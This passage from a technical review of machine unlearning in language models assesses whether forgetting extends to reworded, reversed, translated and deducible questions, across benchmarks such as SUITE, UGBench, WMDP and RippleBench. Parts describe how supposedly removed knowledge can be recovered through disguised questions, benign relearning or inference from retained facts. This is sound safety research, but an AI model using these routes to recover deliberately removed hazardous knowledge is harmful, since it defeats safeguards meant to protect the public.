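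This would also explain why RMU looked better in the test by Singh and colleagues, where it left only 19% of facts known on the same base model. In Lesser Known Facts, 18 of the 20 Challenger questions contain the name. However, the result may not apply to RMU as Li and colleagues used it for WMDP. They trained it on whole scientific papers, in which many different words mark the subject, whereas SUITE trains it on short questions.

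### Trained forms and unseen forms

SUITE's training data improved the overall score of every method except RMU. Most of the gain came on reversed questions, which SUITE adds to the training. With NPO, the number of facts that came out through reversed questions fell from 23 to none. Indirect questions are the true test of reach because neither training set contains them. The number of facts that came out only through indirect questions fell from three to one with NPO, three to two with PDU, three to none with gradient difference and 19 to 15 with RMU. These are all improvements, but most involve only one to three facts.

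Reversed questions may also be easier to unlearn than their number suggests. All 25 ask for the topic, so they have much the same answer, and a model will pass or fail nearly all of them depending on whether it can still produce the word "Challenger". Many of the scores are close to 0 or 100, which fits this explanation.

Better tuning could also account for some of the improvement in the before-and-after comparison. Peleg and colleagues chose the settings for SUITE training using Challenger results that included indirect questions. For the older-style runs, their comparison of settings lists only direct-question scores, along with measures of retention and usefulness. The other three topics offer a cleaner test because they were not used for tuning.

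Peleg and colleagues also ran the methods on all four topics in turn, with SUITE's training data. Direct questions brought out 71 of the 100 facts from the original Llama model, and adding indirect questions raised this to 74, so the indirect form adds almost nothing when a model's knowledge is intact. After unlearning with PDU, direct questions brought out no facts, but the two forms together brought out 20. The corresponding figures were 5 and 12 for NPO, and 0 and 8 for JensUn. Unlearning clearly affects answers to a form of question that was absent from training, since the total fell from 74 to between 8 and 20. But the forgetting is incomplete, and a test with direct questions alone would have missed the 20 facts that remained after PDU.

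Models can still recall facts when asked in a form that was included in the unlearning training. In the same runs, models asked reversed questions about Salem still recalled 80% of the facts after NPO, 72% after gradient difference and 60% after PDU. After NPO, the score on reversed questions was zero for each of the other three topics.

The retain set affects the result too. After older-style training, JensUn and JensUn++ resisted most reversed questions without having trained on any, but accuracy on questions about the shuttle that didn't concern the disaster also fell from 44% to 0. The JensUn++ model, for example, refused to give the year of Challenger's first flight. With SUITE's retain questions, which include the shuttle's earlier history, JensUn++ kept that accuracy at 36%, and the model still knew none of the disaster facts. Some of the reach after older-style training therefore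 came from suppressing too much knowledge about the shuttle.

SUITE also pairs each forget question with a retained question in the same format. A model then can't lower its training loss by reacting to the format, because the forget and retained questions share it. Without the pairing, the share of Challenger facts known in any form rose from 12% to 28% for NPO, from 36% to 72% for PDU, and from 4% to 40% for gradient difference.

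### How JensUn++ works

JensUn and JensUn++ train the model toward a fixed reply. Both measure the distance from that reply with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ through their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The Jensen–Shannon version lies between 0 and $\log 2$, so the forget loss can't grow without limit the way it does in gradient difference. Both methods use the same measure on the retain set to keep the model's output close to the original model's.

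JensUn's fixed reply is "No idea", though in practice the model often produces strings such as "NoNoNo". JensUn++ uses a refusal modelled on what the original model says when someone asks about things that don't exist. It also trains the model to refuse after it has begun to answer. For a forget question with an answer $|y|$ tokens long, the training example contains the first $i$ tokens of the true answer and then the refusal. Half the time $i$ is 0. Otherwise its probability is

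$$\pi(i)=0.5\cdot\frac{1/i}{\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}1/k}$$

For a three-token answer, the model sees one token of the answer before the refusal 27% of the time, two tokens 14% of the time and all three 9% of the time.

When Peleg and colleagues removed this step, the model revealed 48% of the Challenger facts under some form of question, compared with none when the step was included. Training loss without the step still fell below one millionth. The model had learned its training questions almost perfectly, but the low loss was very little indication of how it would respond to other wordings.

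After JensUn++ unlearned the four topics in turn, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-3-3B and Qwen3.5-9B each still recalled 3% of the facts in at least one form, down from 95%, 88% and 89% respectively. When it unlearned all four topics at once, they recalled 8%, 0% and 10%. JensUn did about as well on Qwen, with 2% in sequence and 4% at once. But after its sequential runs, 73% to 92% of the answers to forget questions were gibberish, depending on the model, while JensUn++ produced almost no gibberish. Consistent refusals are better for users, but they don't by themselves show whether the fact has been removed from the weights.

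### Aliases and linked questions

In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) define the "unlearning scope", or what a model should forget, more broadly. If the forget corpus contains the question "Who is the son of Prince Charles?" with the answer Prince William, one of Charles's two sons, the scope also includes rewordings, the same question with Charles called Charles Philip Arthur George, and the reversed question of who William's father is. It also includes one-hop questions, which use the forgotten fact as a step toward another fact, such as the birthday of Charles's son. Deducing a forgotten fact from others that the model retains is a separate problem.

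UGBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, covers 13 unlearning methods on two models, Phi-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. It uses facts about invented authors from TOFU, questions about the Harry Potter books, and facts from ZsRE, a dataset used in research on editing single facts. For ZsRE, they trained the model on the facts and then applied unlearning to a quarter of them. They used a model trained only on the retained facts as the reference.

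On ZsRE, Phi-1.3B unlearned with NPO still gave the correct answer an average probability of 69% for reversed questions, 83% for aliases and 93% for one-hop questions, compared with 17%, 17% and 19% for the reference model. Gradient ascent did about as badly as NPO.

In much of the benchmark, the models forgot little even when the questions kept their original wording, so the results are poor evidence that unlearning fails to carry over to new wording. After LLaMA-2-7B was trained with NPO to forget 5% of the TOFU questions, it still gave the correct answers a probability of 84% on the original wording and 61% on the rephrased questions. On Harry Potter, the figures were 65% and 63%. In both cases, the rephrased questions brought out the facts no better than the originals did. The unlearning may have been weak because Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates so that all methods kept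 a similar level of general usefulness.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, provided a more informative test because it forgot more under the same methods. Its answers were scored with ROUGE, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the output in the right order. After NPO with a retain loss, the ROUGE score was 58% for the original questions, 59% for rewordings and 74% for one-hop questions. Other methods showed much the same pattern. Forgetting extended almost fully to the rewordings but much less to the one-hop questions, although some of the gap between the one-hop questions and the others may have existed before unlearning.

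Wang and colleagues also propose a method, PerMU, that adds random noise to the words in a question that most affect the model's answer, usually the subject's name. The noise stops the model from recalling the fact. They take the resulting probabilities for the next word, subtract a tenth of the probabilities without noise, and train the model to match the result. On the rephrased TOFU questions, the correct answers had a probability of 32% after PerMU, against 53% after the best of the other methods. On the original questions, the figures were 39% and 79%. PerMU seems to make the model forget more in general, and its advantage is no greater on the rephrased questions than on the original ones.

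### Varying the forget data

If forgetting attaches to the wording of the examples, more varied examples should help. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found evidence for this in a different kind of experiment. Further training on harmless text can bring back facts that a model seemed to have forgotten, and they wanted to know which feature of the harmless text was responsible. They measured the similarity of two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ by

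$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid" are both 30 characters long and differ by eight changes, which gives a similarity of 0.73.

Yoon and colleagues made a LLaMA-2-7B model forget ten of TOFU's authors, then tried to bring back their full names by retraining the model on two sets of harmless questions. One set asked other things about the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions. Average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the same authors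 brought back no names, however long it lasted. Retraining on the similarly worded questions brought names back after a few steps. NPO and SCRUB were also more vulnerable to shared wording than to a shared subject.

Unlearning seems to have suppressed a sentence pattern as well as a set of names. Yoon and colleagues' remedy is syntactic diversification, which paraphrases the forget questions into many sentence structures before unlearning. They report that this makes relearning harder, speeds up forgetting and does less damage to the model's general usefulness. Their main concern is relearning, so the result is only indirect evidence that the method helps unlearning reach other wordings of the same fact.

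The experiments with SUITE show that adding paraphrases to the forget data has limits. The older-style set had 15 variants of every direct question. After NPO training on that set, reversed questions could still recover 92% of the Challenger facts, and after RMU training, indirect questions still recovered most of them. All the variants in the set named the disaster and asked for the fact. Developers who want forgetting to hold when the question is reversed probably have to include reversed questions in the forget data, or use a method such as JensUn++ that depends less on them.

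### Other languages

The evidence on translation is thinner. Peleg and colleagues asked the models each direct question in ten altered forms that had not been used in training or tuning. Two were translations, one into French and one into Spanish. The rest included scrambled word order, role-play, and letters replaced by digits. They report a single worst-case score across all ten, which is an upper limit on how much knowledge the two translations could have brought out.

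The original Llama-3.2-3B gave 64% of the facts in answer to at least one disguised question. After it unlearned the four topics in turn, this fell to 10% with gradient difference, 5% with PDU, 3% with NPO, 2% with JensUn and 0% with JensUn++. Training on English data therefore also removed most of the French and Spanish answers that the original model could give. The transfer was less complete when the model unlearned all four topics at once. With JensUn, it then gave none of the facts in answer to direct English questions but 7% in answer to disguised ones, and with PDU it gave 16%.

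French and Spanish are easy tests because they share an alphabet with English, and many of the answers are names or numbers that look the same in all three languages. A language with another script would be a harder test. Yoon and colleagues also cite Lynch and colleagues (2024), who found that translated questions still drew forgotten information out of unlearned models.

In SUITE, reversing the question recovered more facts than changing its language or disguising its text. After NPO had unlearned all four topics at once, the ten disguises together recovered 8% of the facts, while reversed questions in ordinary English recovered 26%.

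## Facts that can be worked out from what the model still knows

A model may not answer a question in any wording and still retain other facts that imply the answer. For example, anyone who gets the clock times of Challenger's liftoff and break-up from a model can subtract them to find how long the flight lasted. Family relationships are a clearer example because their rules have fewer exceptions. Suppose a model has learned that A is C's grandparent, A is B's parent and B is C's parent. Deleting the grandparent fact achieves little, because the two parent facts imply it.

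Let $K$ be the set of facts the model knows and $R$ a set of rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent". The deductive closure of $K$, written $\Omega(K,R)$, contains $K$ and everything that follows from it under the rules. To compute it, one applies every rule to $K$, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use the closure to define deep unlearning. A method that removes a set of facts $U$ has deeply unlearned the target fact $k$ if

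$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\;R)$$

Unlearning is superficial if the method removes $k$ but leaves facts that imply it.

In the family above, a developer can meet the condition by deleting the grandparent fact and either of the parent facts. Now suppose the model also knows that B is D's parent and that C and D are full siblings, and that the rules include "full siblings have the same parents". Deleting "A is C's grandparent" and "B is C's parent" no longer works. The facts about D imply that B is C's parent, and the grandparent fact then follows as before. Three other deletions do work:

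- "A is C's grandparent" and "A is B's parent";
- "A is C's grandparent", "B is C's parent" and "B is D's parent";
- "A is C's grandparent", "B is C's parent" and "C and D are siblings".

Each of these sets is minimal, so putting any one fact back would make the target deducible again. A minimal set can contain more facts than another, and removing the smallest set may not sacrifice the least useful knowledge. If A is famous and users often ask about A's children, a developer might prefer to remove two obscure facts about C and D.

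### Deep unlearning of a single fact

Wu and colleagues measure success by recall, the largest share of any minimal deletion set that the method has removed:

$$\text{Recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

They measure excess deletion with accuracy, the share of facts outside the best-matching set $U^*$ that the model still knows. A perfect method would score 1 on both measures. Finding the best match exactly can be computationally infeasible, so they generate many minimal sets by random search. For more than half of the facts in their data, the search found between 6 and 17 different sets.

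Any exact recall below 1 means that the target can still be deduced, because a deletion that blocks every deduction must contain a whole minimal set. For example, a method that deletes only "A is C's grandparent" and "B is C's parent" removes two of the three facts in one minimal set, for a recall of 0.67, but the target still follows from the remaining facts. Wu and colleagues report results at a recall of 0.8, which is therefore a lenient threshold.

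The EDU-RELAT dataset describes 100 invented people through 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, with 48 rules about families. The researchers invented the data because real knowledge bases have too many gaps, with some recording that one country borders another but omitting the reverse. They trained four models on the facts and then tried to make them unlearn 55 of the family relationships, one at a time. Besides gradient ascent and NPO, they tested two methods that first overtrain a copy of the model on the relationship to be unlearned. The task vector method subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model, and Who's Harry Potter makes a similar correction to the output probabilities.

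The table gives the percentage of other facts that each model still knew once recall had reached 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66 | 53 | 56 | 13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 62 | 41 | 56 | 21 |
| Llama2-7b | 77 | 69 | 64 | 7 |
| Llama3-8b | 72 | 74 | 63 | 19 |

Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little other loss. But to reach a recall of 0.8 on Llama3-8b, it also removed 28% of the other facts, almost 200 in all, to unlearn one fact. The Who's Harry Potter method did worst because its recall levelled off at a low value, however strong the setting.

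The methods trained only on the target, so any loss of supporting facts came from forgetting that spread. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent removed about 40% of the family facts but less than 20% of the biographical ones. Supporting facts were lost at a higher rate than family facts in general, but part of that difference arises because recall counts the target itself and uses whichever minimal set fits best. A retain set might have limited the damage, but none of the four methods used one. Still, forgetting did not spread selectively enough to remove the facts from which the target can be deduced and spare the rest.

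### Evidence that comes in degrees

Outside family trees, one fact often makes another likely without proving it. For example, someone who signs a company's executive decisions and attends its board meetings is probably an executive. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed rules with a graph of related facts, each weighted by the model's confidence in it.

They ask the unlearned model whether a candidate fact is true, with the options Yes, No and Unknown, and adjust the resulting probabilities so that they match how often the model is right. They then compute the entropy

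$$H=-\sum_i P_i\log_2 P_i$$

which is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer and 1 when it splits it evenly between two. A fact enters the graph if the model chooses Yes and $H$ is at most 1. Starting from the subject of the target fact, the search follows such facts for up to three steps. The candidates come from YAGO3-10, a database of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. A separate language model, o4-mini, then reads the graph and rates from 0 to 5 how strongly it supports the target. The final score is the average relative fall in that rating after unlearning, so 1 means complete forgetting and 0 means none.

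Wei and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 200 target facts for each model. Scores based on the graph of related facts were lower than scores based on the target fact alone, by more than 30% in over half of the settings. Many of those large percentages come from settings in which the model had hardly forgotten anything. In one, the score fell from 0.037 to −0.003, a drop of 108%. In the 12 settings where the score for the target fact alone was at least 0.6, counting the related facts lowered it by 2% to 31%.

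Ten of those 12 settings also changed the model's answers to more than a fifth of the neighbouring facts that had no bearing on the target. One of the two exceptions was the LoRA version of NPO on Llama, which trains only a small set of added weights. It kept 94% of the neighbouring answers, and its score fell from 0.69 to 0.59 once the graph was included. SCRUB, which trains the model to match its original outputs on everything except the target, scored 0.96 directly and 0.94 with the graph on Qwen, but it changed 39% of the neighbouring answers. It is easier to stop a model from inferring a fact by damaging many of the facts around it than by identifying the ones that support the inference.

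In one example from Wei and colleagues, unlearning lowered the model's confidence that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place, a Toronto office complex. But the model still associated the architects with Brookfield Office Properties and still identified that company as the owner of Brookfield Place. The judge model inferred the deleted fact from these two remaining facts. That is a reasonable guess, though far from a deduction, since a property company can own buildings by many architects. Wei and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of three PhD students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. They also read the judge's reasoning on those targets and found no case in which it relied on outside knowledge.

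### The argument from benign fragments

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, apply the same idea to hazardous knowledge. They argue that a model can rebuild a dangerous capability after unlearning by recombining harmless knowledge that it has kept. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Hazardous knowledge can be worked out from simpler pieces of knowledge.
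2. The pieces are harmless by themselves and useful for legitimate work, so the developer keeps them.
3. The model, or someone using it, can find the right pieces and combine them.
4. Removing the hazardous knowledge therefore does not remove the capability.

The opening premise holds only for some knowledge. Anyone can calculate the length of Challenger's flight from its start and end times, but general engineering knowledge isn't enough to work out that the seal failed in the right-hand booster. Investigators had to find that out from the evidence. A fact of this kind can't be reconstructed unless the model retains something specific that points to it. How much hazardous knowledge can be inferred rather than observed is an empirical question that experiments on family trees can't answer.

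Barez and colleagues add that, after losing one way of making a substance, a model may come up with another that uses different materials. It can do this without recovering the deleted fact, and this is part of the wider problem of procedures built from known components.

The premise that the pieces are harmless explains why the problem is hard to fix without losing useful knowledge. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) conclude from the argument in *RippleBench* that a clean removal would have to remove the fragments too. It only has to remove enough of them to break every combination that yields the hazardous fact, as the minimal deletion sets show. In the larger family example, deleting one supporting fact was enough and the other three could stay. Even one deletion is a serious loss, though, if biologists or security engineers use that fact every day.

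### Whether the model can make the inference

The third premise is the hardest to test, and neither of the evaluations above tests it directly. Wu and colleagues work out what is deducible by applying rules outside the model. Wei and colleagues give their judge the target fact and a set of related facts. Checking whether a stated conclusion follows from a prepared list is much easier than finding an unknown conclusion among everything a model knows. Someone trying to find out who designed Brookfield Place doesn't have the name to guide the search. Both studies therefore show that enough information remains to deduce the fact, but not that a person without the answer would find it.

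Language models are also unreliable at combining facts without writing out the steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of two-step inference, states this problem in its title. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes such inference inside a model as a probabilistic process of recall and extraction, in which information from different steps can appear at the same position in the text. On this account, a model that knows both parent facts might still fail when asked directly for C's grandparent.

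Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested unlearned models on questions that need several steps. They built questions in six logical forms from facts in Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, and compared accuracy before and after unlearning. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO cut accuracy by 72% on direct questions and 61% on simple chains, but by only 31% on questions answered by elimination and 27% on questions that reason backward from a false consequence. On the same model, RMU cut accuracy by 22% on direct questions, 81% on elimination and 11% on backward reasoning. A test with only direct questions and simple chains would have missed these differences.

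But unlike the family example, many of these questions ask for something that follows from the forgotten fact. In one, the forgotten fact is that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the question asks on which continent he held citizenship. A correct answer suggests that the model can still use the forgotten fact in reasoning, or that it associates the man with Europe directly. It doesn't show that the model rebuilt the fact from others. The indirect questions in SUITE have a similar limit, since their clues mainly identify the subject. None of these experiments quite runs a direct test, which would remove a fact, confirm that the model still knows the supporting facts, and ask it to derive the missing one.

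Models that reason in writing make the premise more plausible. A model that first writes "A is B's parent" and "B is C's parent" has both facts in front of it and no longer needs to combine them silently. It can also try many lines of reasoning and check the results against one another. In terms of the definition, a stronger reasoner has a larger set of rules, and more rules can only enlarge the closure:

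$$R\subseteq R'\;\Rightarrow\;\Omega(K,R)\subseteq\Omega(K,R')$$

Deleting "A is C's grandparent" and "B is C's parent" is enough to stop a reasoner that knows only the rule about grandparents from working out that A is C's grandparent. A reasoner with the same stored facts that also knows the rule about siblings can still work it out. So a forget corpus that was adequate for one model may be inadequate for a later model with the same knowledge and better reasoning.

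A user can also collect the supporting facts from the unlearned model and do the reasoning by hand or with another model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that users can add their own information through the prompt too. Someone who already knows that B is C's parent only needs the model to name B's parent to identify C's grandparent. Added information enlarges $K$ just as better reasoning enlarges $R$, and the developer doesn't control either one.

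### Cutting every route

For inferable facts, a forget corpus is complete when it breaks every route to each target. A longer list of targets doesn't ensure this. Suppose a model forgets 1,000 grandparent facts from a large family tree but keeps the parent facts. All 1,000 can still be inferred. Adding another thousand grandparent facts to the forget corpus wouldn't change this, but adding a much smaller number of well-chosen parent facts could block all of the inferences. Some links can't be removed without doing unacceptable damage to the model. For example, the length of Challenger's flight can be found by subtracting one clock time from another, and a model needs subtraction for too many other things, so one of the times has to be forgotten instead.

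*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the study by Wei and colleagues, introduces DUMIC, a method that chooses the supporting facts automatically. DUMIC searches the model for chains of facts that lead from the subject of the target to its object, and uses a language model to discard chains that don't support the target. It then finds the minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every remaining chain when removed. Each fact is weighted by the model's confidence in it, on the assumption that firmly held facts are more worth keeping.

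In the family example, suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that A is B's parent, 0.4 that B is C's parent, 0.6 that B is D's parent and 0.3 that C and D are siblings. Removing the link between A and B loses 0.9 of confidence, and removing both of B's links to the children loses 1.0. The smallest loss is 0.7, from removing "B is C's parent" and "C and D are siblings", although this removes two facts instead of one. Confidence is only a rough guide to value, since a low-confidence fact may matter a great deal to a specialist.

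Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 facts about Harry Potter characters for each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. Their score measures how much unlearning weakened the supporting chains. A chain's strength is the model's lowest confidence in any of its facts, and the chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any of them wrong. The table gives this score and, in brackets, the share of answers about unrelated neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

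| Method and model | Targets only | All supporting facts found | Minimum cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, Qwen | 0.80 (0.89) | 0.96 (0.71) | 0.93 (0.75) |
| NPO with retain loss, Qwen | 0.56 (0.95) | 0.95 (0.61) | 0.88 (0.89) |
| Gradient ascent, Gemma | 0.55 (0.89) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.69 (0.91) |
| NPO with retain loss, Gemma | 0.39 (0.93) | 1.00 (0.20) | 0.58 (0.84) |

The minimum cut broke more chains than unlearning the targets alone, and it usually did much less damage than unlearning every supporting fact. On Gemma, gradient ascent on every supporting fact scored a perfect 1.00, but only by breaking the model, whose score on a separate reasoning test also fell to zero. Unlearning the targets alone scored higher than the family example would suggest, at least on Qwen. Forgetting may have spread from the targets to their supporting facts. Or some targets may themselves be links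 in the chains behind others, since Wang and colleagues picked the targets with the most supporting chains, all from one fictional world.

A cut can only break chains that the search has found. The search found 1,376 valid chains on Gemma and 2,618 on Qwen, compared with 2,794 and 3,197 from a reference graph built from the books. It found this many only because it also read candidate names from the model's internal activations. When it used only the model's stated answers, it found 828 chains on Gemma and none for 24% of the targets.

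Adding targets made the forgetting less complete. With DUMIC on Qwen, the average score over five unlearning methods was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have found a smaller share of the chains that lead to the additional targets, which would leave more of those chains intact.

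## Related facts that the forget corpus never contained

If a forget corpus says only that Challenger flew for 73 seconds and the model also forgets that a booster seal failed, forgetting has spread to a separate fact in the same field. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat only some unlearning tasks as needing this kind of reach. They train a filter to recognize prompts about whatever the model should forget. For people and copyrighted books, they train it on the whole forget set, which covers the target completely. For WMDP, they train it on synthetic stand-ins and hold back the real questions for the test.

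Most unlearning methods change the model's weights instead, and the results of experiments on them seem to conflict. In some experiments, forgetting extends to unseen questions and even whole exam subjects, while in others the model retains much of its knowledge of topics closely related to the target.

### The private biology questions

Li and colleagues tested unlearning on the 122 biology questions they had kept private. They applied CUT, the predecessor of RMU, to Zephyr-7B and to a larger model, Yi-34B. Before and after unlearning, each model scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones.

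The private scores appear only in a chart, but the public scores indicate roughly where they lie. Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and Yi's fell from 76.3% to 30.9%. (These scores differ slightly from the RMU results because this experiment used an earlier, larger set of questions.) If the public questions stand in for facts in the corpus, the transfer ratio is close to 1.

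How well this result measures the effect on held-out facts depends on what was in the corpus. The private questions were written through the same process as the public ones, and the forget corpus includes papers that the question writers used. Li and colleagues don't say whether they removed the papers behind the 122 private questions. If they didn't, the models may have trained on text that states the private facts. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so Zephyr's true accuracy on such questions could be 37% after unlearning, which would lower the ratio to about 0.8.

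The test does support Li and colleagues' more modest claim that a low score on WMDP biology goes with a low score on more sensitive biology questions. But the scores are for CUT, and RMU may behave differently.

### Losses in neighbouring exam subjects

Better evidence of spread comes from MMLU, whose questions have no connection with WMDP's papers or question writers. The table shows accuracy before and after CUT removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from each model. The numbers in brackets are the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost,

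$$\frac{\text{before}-\text{after}}{\text{before}-25},$$

capped at 100%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 → 29.3 (89%) | 76.3 → 30.9 (88%) |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 22.9 (100%) | 56.6 → 27.7 (91%) |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 → 64.6 (2%) | 88.2 → 81.9 (10%) |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 → 24.9 (100%) | 45.8 → 29.2 (80%) |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 (34%) | 84.0 → 46.0 (64%) |
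| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 (12%) | 67.0 → 52.0 (36%) |
| All of MMLU | 58.5 → 57.0 (4%) | 72.9 → 69.0 (8%) |

Both models lost nearly all measurable knowledge of virology, although the virology exam is introductory and the forget corpus consisted of research papers. Research papers tend not to state introductory facts, so the corpus probably lacked many of the exam's answers, though Li and colleagues did not check. They count the loss as a fault because medical students and biologists need this knowledge. The loss is still the clearest sign in their results that forgetting can reach facts outside the corpus. Zephyr's college biology score barely moved, so its forgetting did not spread to biology in general.

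The computing results are less clear. The two MMLU computing exams have only 100 questions each, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Zephyr's 13-point loss in computer security is not much larger than that, but Yi's 38-point loss is far too large to be chance. Yi also lost more than Zephyr in the neighbouring subjects generally, but this may not be due to its size, because Li and colleagues gave the retain loss a much smaller weight for Yi.

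CUT was also used to make Zephyr unlearn three harmless subjects, with openly licensed textbooks as the forget corpus. For each subject, Zephyr was tested on MMLU exams it should fail after unlearning and on closely related ones it should still pass.

| Textbooks | Exams to forget | Related exams to keep | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics: 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |
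| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence: 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics: 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |

The textbooks and the exams come from different sources, so this resembles the textbook test that scasper proposed. Unlearning the textbooks lowered exam accuracy in all three subjects. Zephyr also lost 84% of its above-chance accuracy in jurisprudence and 43% in econometrics. Law textbooks may discuss jurisprudence directly, so some of the jurisprudence loss may not be spread to related facts. Mathematics accuracy held up, but it was low to begin with, and Li and colleagues had removed most of the equations from the textbooks.

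Results also depend on the unlearning method. Deeb and Roger compared several kinds of forget text on WMDP-Deduped, the version of the benchmark with fewer overlapping questions, allowing at most a 5% loss of accuracy on retained questions. RMU worked better than gradient difference when the forget texts covered related subjects but did not necessarily contain the tested facts. Gradient difference did best when both the forget data and the test consisted of multiple-choice questions and the loss counted only the answer. Deeb and Roger suggest that forgetting with RMU may generalize more.

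Their suggestion fits the two objectives, since gradient difference targets particular strings and RMU disrupts whole passages. But the comparison covers one dataset, and Deeb and Roger estimate that sampling error in their accuracies is up to about 5.5 points, so a small advantage would be weak evidence. The related texts may also happen to contain some of the tested facts.

### RippleBench

Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench to measure how the effects of unlearning change with distance from the target. They had Claude Sonnet 4 name the Wikipedia topic behind each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, which gave 584 topics. For each topic, a search tool ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles with the most similar embeddings. Claude then extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them. This produced 352,961 different questions, with at least 2,600 at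 each rank.

For influenza B virus, the ten nearest articles cover other influenza viruses and related subjects. Rhinovirus appears between ranks 50 and 100, and herd immunity between 250 and 500. After rank 500, the search returns pages such as lists of films. When crowd workers chose between an article ranked close to the topic and one ranked far away, they picked the closer one 85–97% of the time.

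If $c$ is the target topic, $\theta$ the original model and $\theta'$ the unlearned one, the ripple effect at distance $x$ is the average loss of accuracy on topics $c'$ at that distance:

$$\mathcal{R}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c':\,d(c,c')=x}\left[U(\theta,c')-U(\theta',c')\right]$$

Here $U$ is the model's accuracy on questions about a topic, and $d$ is either the rank of the article or the similarity of the embeddings.

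Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All eight reduced accuracy most near the target, and accuracy recovered farther away with nearly all of them. It recovered smoothly with ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge. Gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to withstand later retraining, greatly reduced accuracy at every distance. ELM's accuracy curve was almost the same on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

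Unlearned models did far worse on WMDP's own questions than on questions about the nearest Wikipedia articles, which is evidence that the forgetting was local. Rinberg and colleagues call this difference the "bomb-next-door" gap. They warn that an evaluator who looks only at WMDP may think a model has lost a concept when it has "only unlearned the exact items used during training".

### Whether the models forgot only exact items

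That explanation assumes that the models trained on WMDP's questions. In the standard setup, models train on papers and never see the questions. RippleBench takes its models from a comparison by Che and colleagues (2025) and does not state what their forget data was. If it was the usual collection of papers, a low WMDP score shows that forgetting carried over from the papers to unseen questions. The gap would then mean that unlearning affected WMDP's questions more than Wikipedia's facts, which is a much weaker claim. If the models trained on the questions, the explanation could be right.

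In RippleBench, all eight models did worse on articles close to the forgotten material than on distant ones. This is evidence against the idea that unlearning removes only the exact items in the forget data, because a model that had lost only those items would do equally well on both.

The Wikipedia questions may also be easier than WMDP's. Crowd workers who hadn't seen the source facts answered 47.6% of a sample correctly and chose "I don't know" for 26.8%, so they were right about 65% of the time when they gave an answer. The sample contained only questions that a language model had rated as easy, so these figures don't describe the full set. But at least some of the questions need little specialist knowledge, and a model could still answer those after losing what it knew about the topic.

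Rinberg and colleagues point out that question quality does not change with distance, and they take this as evidence that the gap isn't an artefact of how they built the benchmark. But this check only compares Wikipedia questions with each other, so it doesn't show that those questions are as hard as the ones WMDP's experts wrote.

RippleBench's answer key is also unbalanced. The correct answer is C for 44.1% of the questions and B for 37.6%, so a model with no relevant knowledge could score 44% by always answering C. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between a model's scores before and after unlearning, because the questions are the same. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change the model's bias toward certain letters, and a damaged model may well favour one letter. A bias toward C would make its score overstate its knowledge, while a bias toward A would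 make the score understate it.

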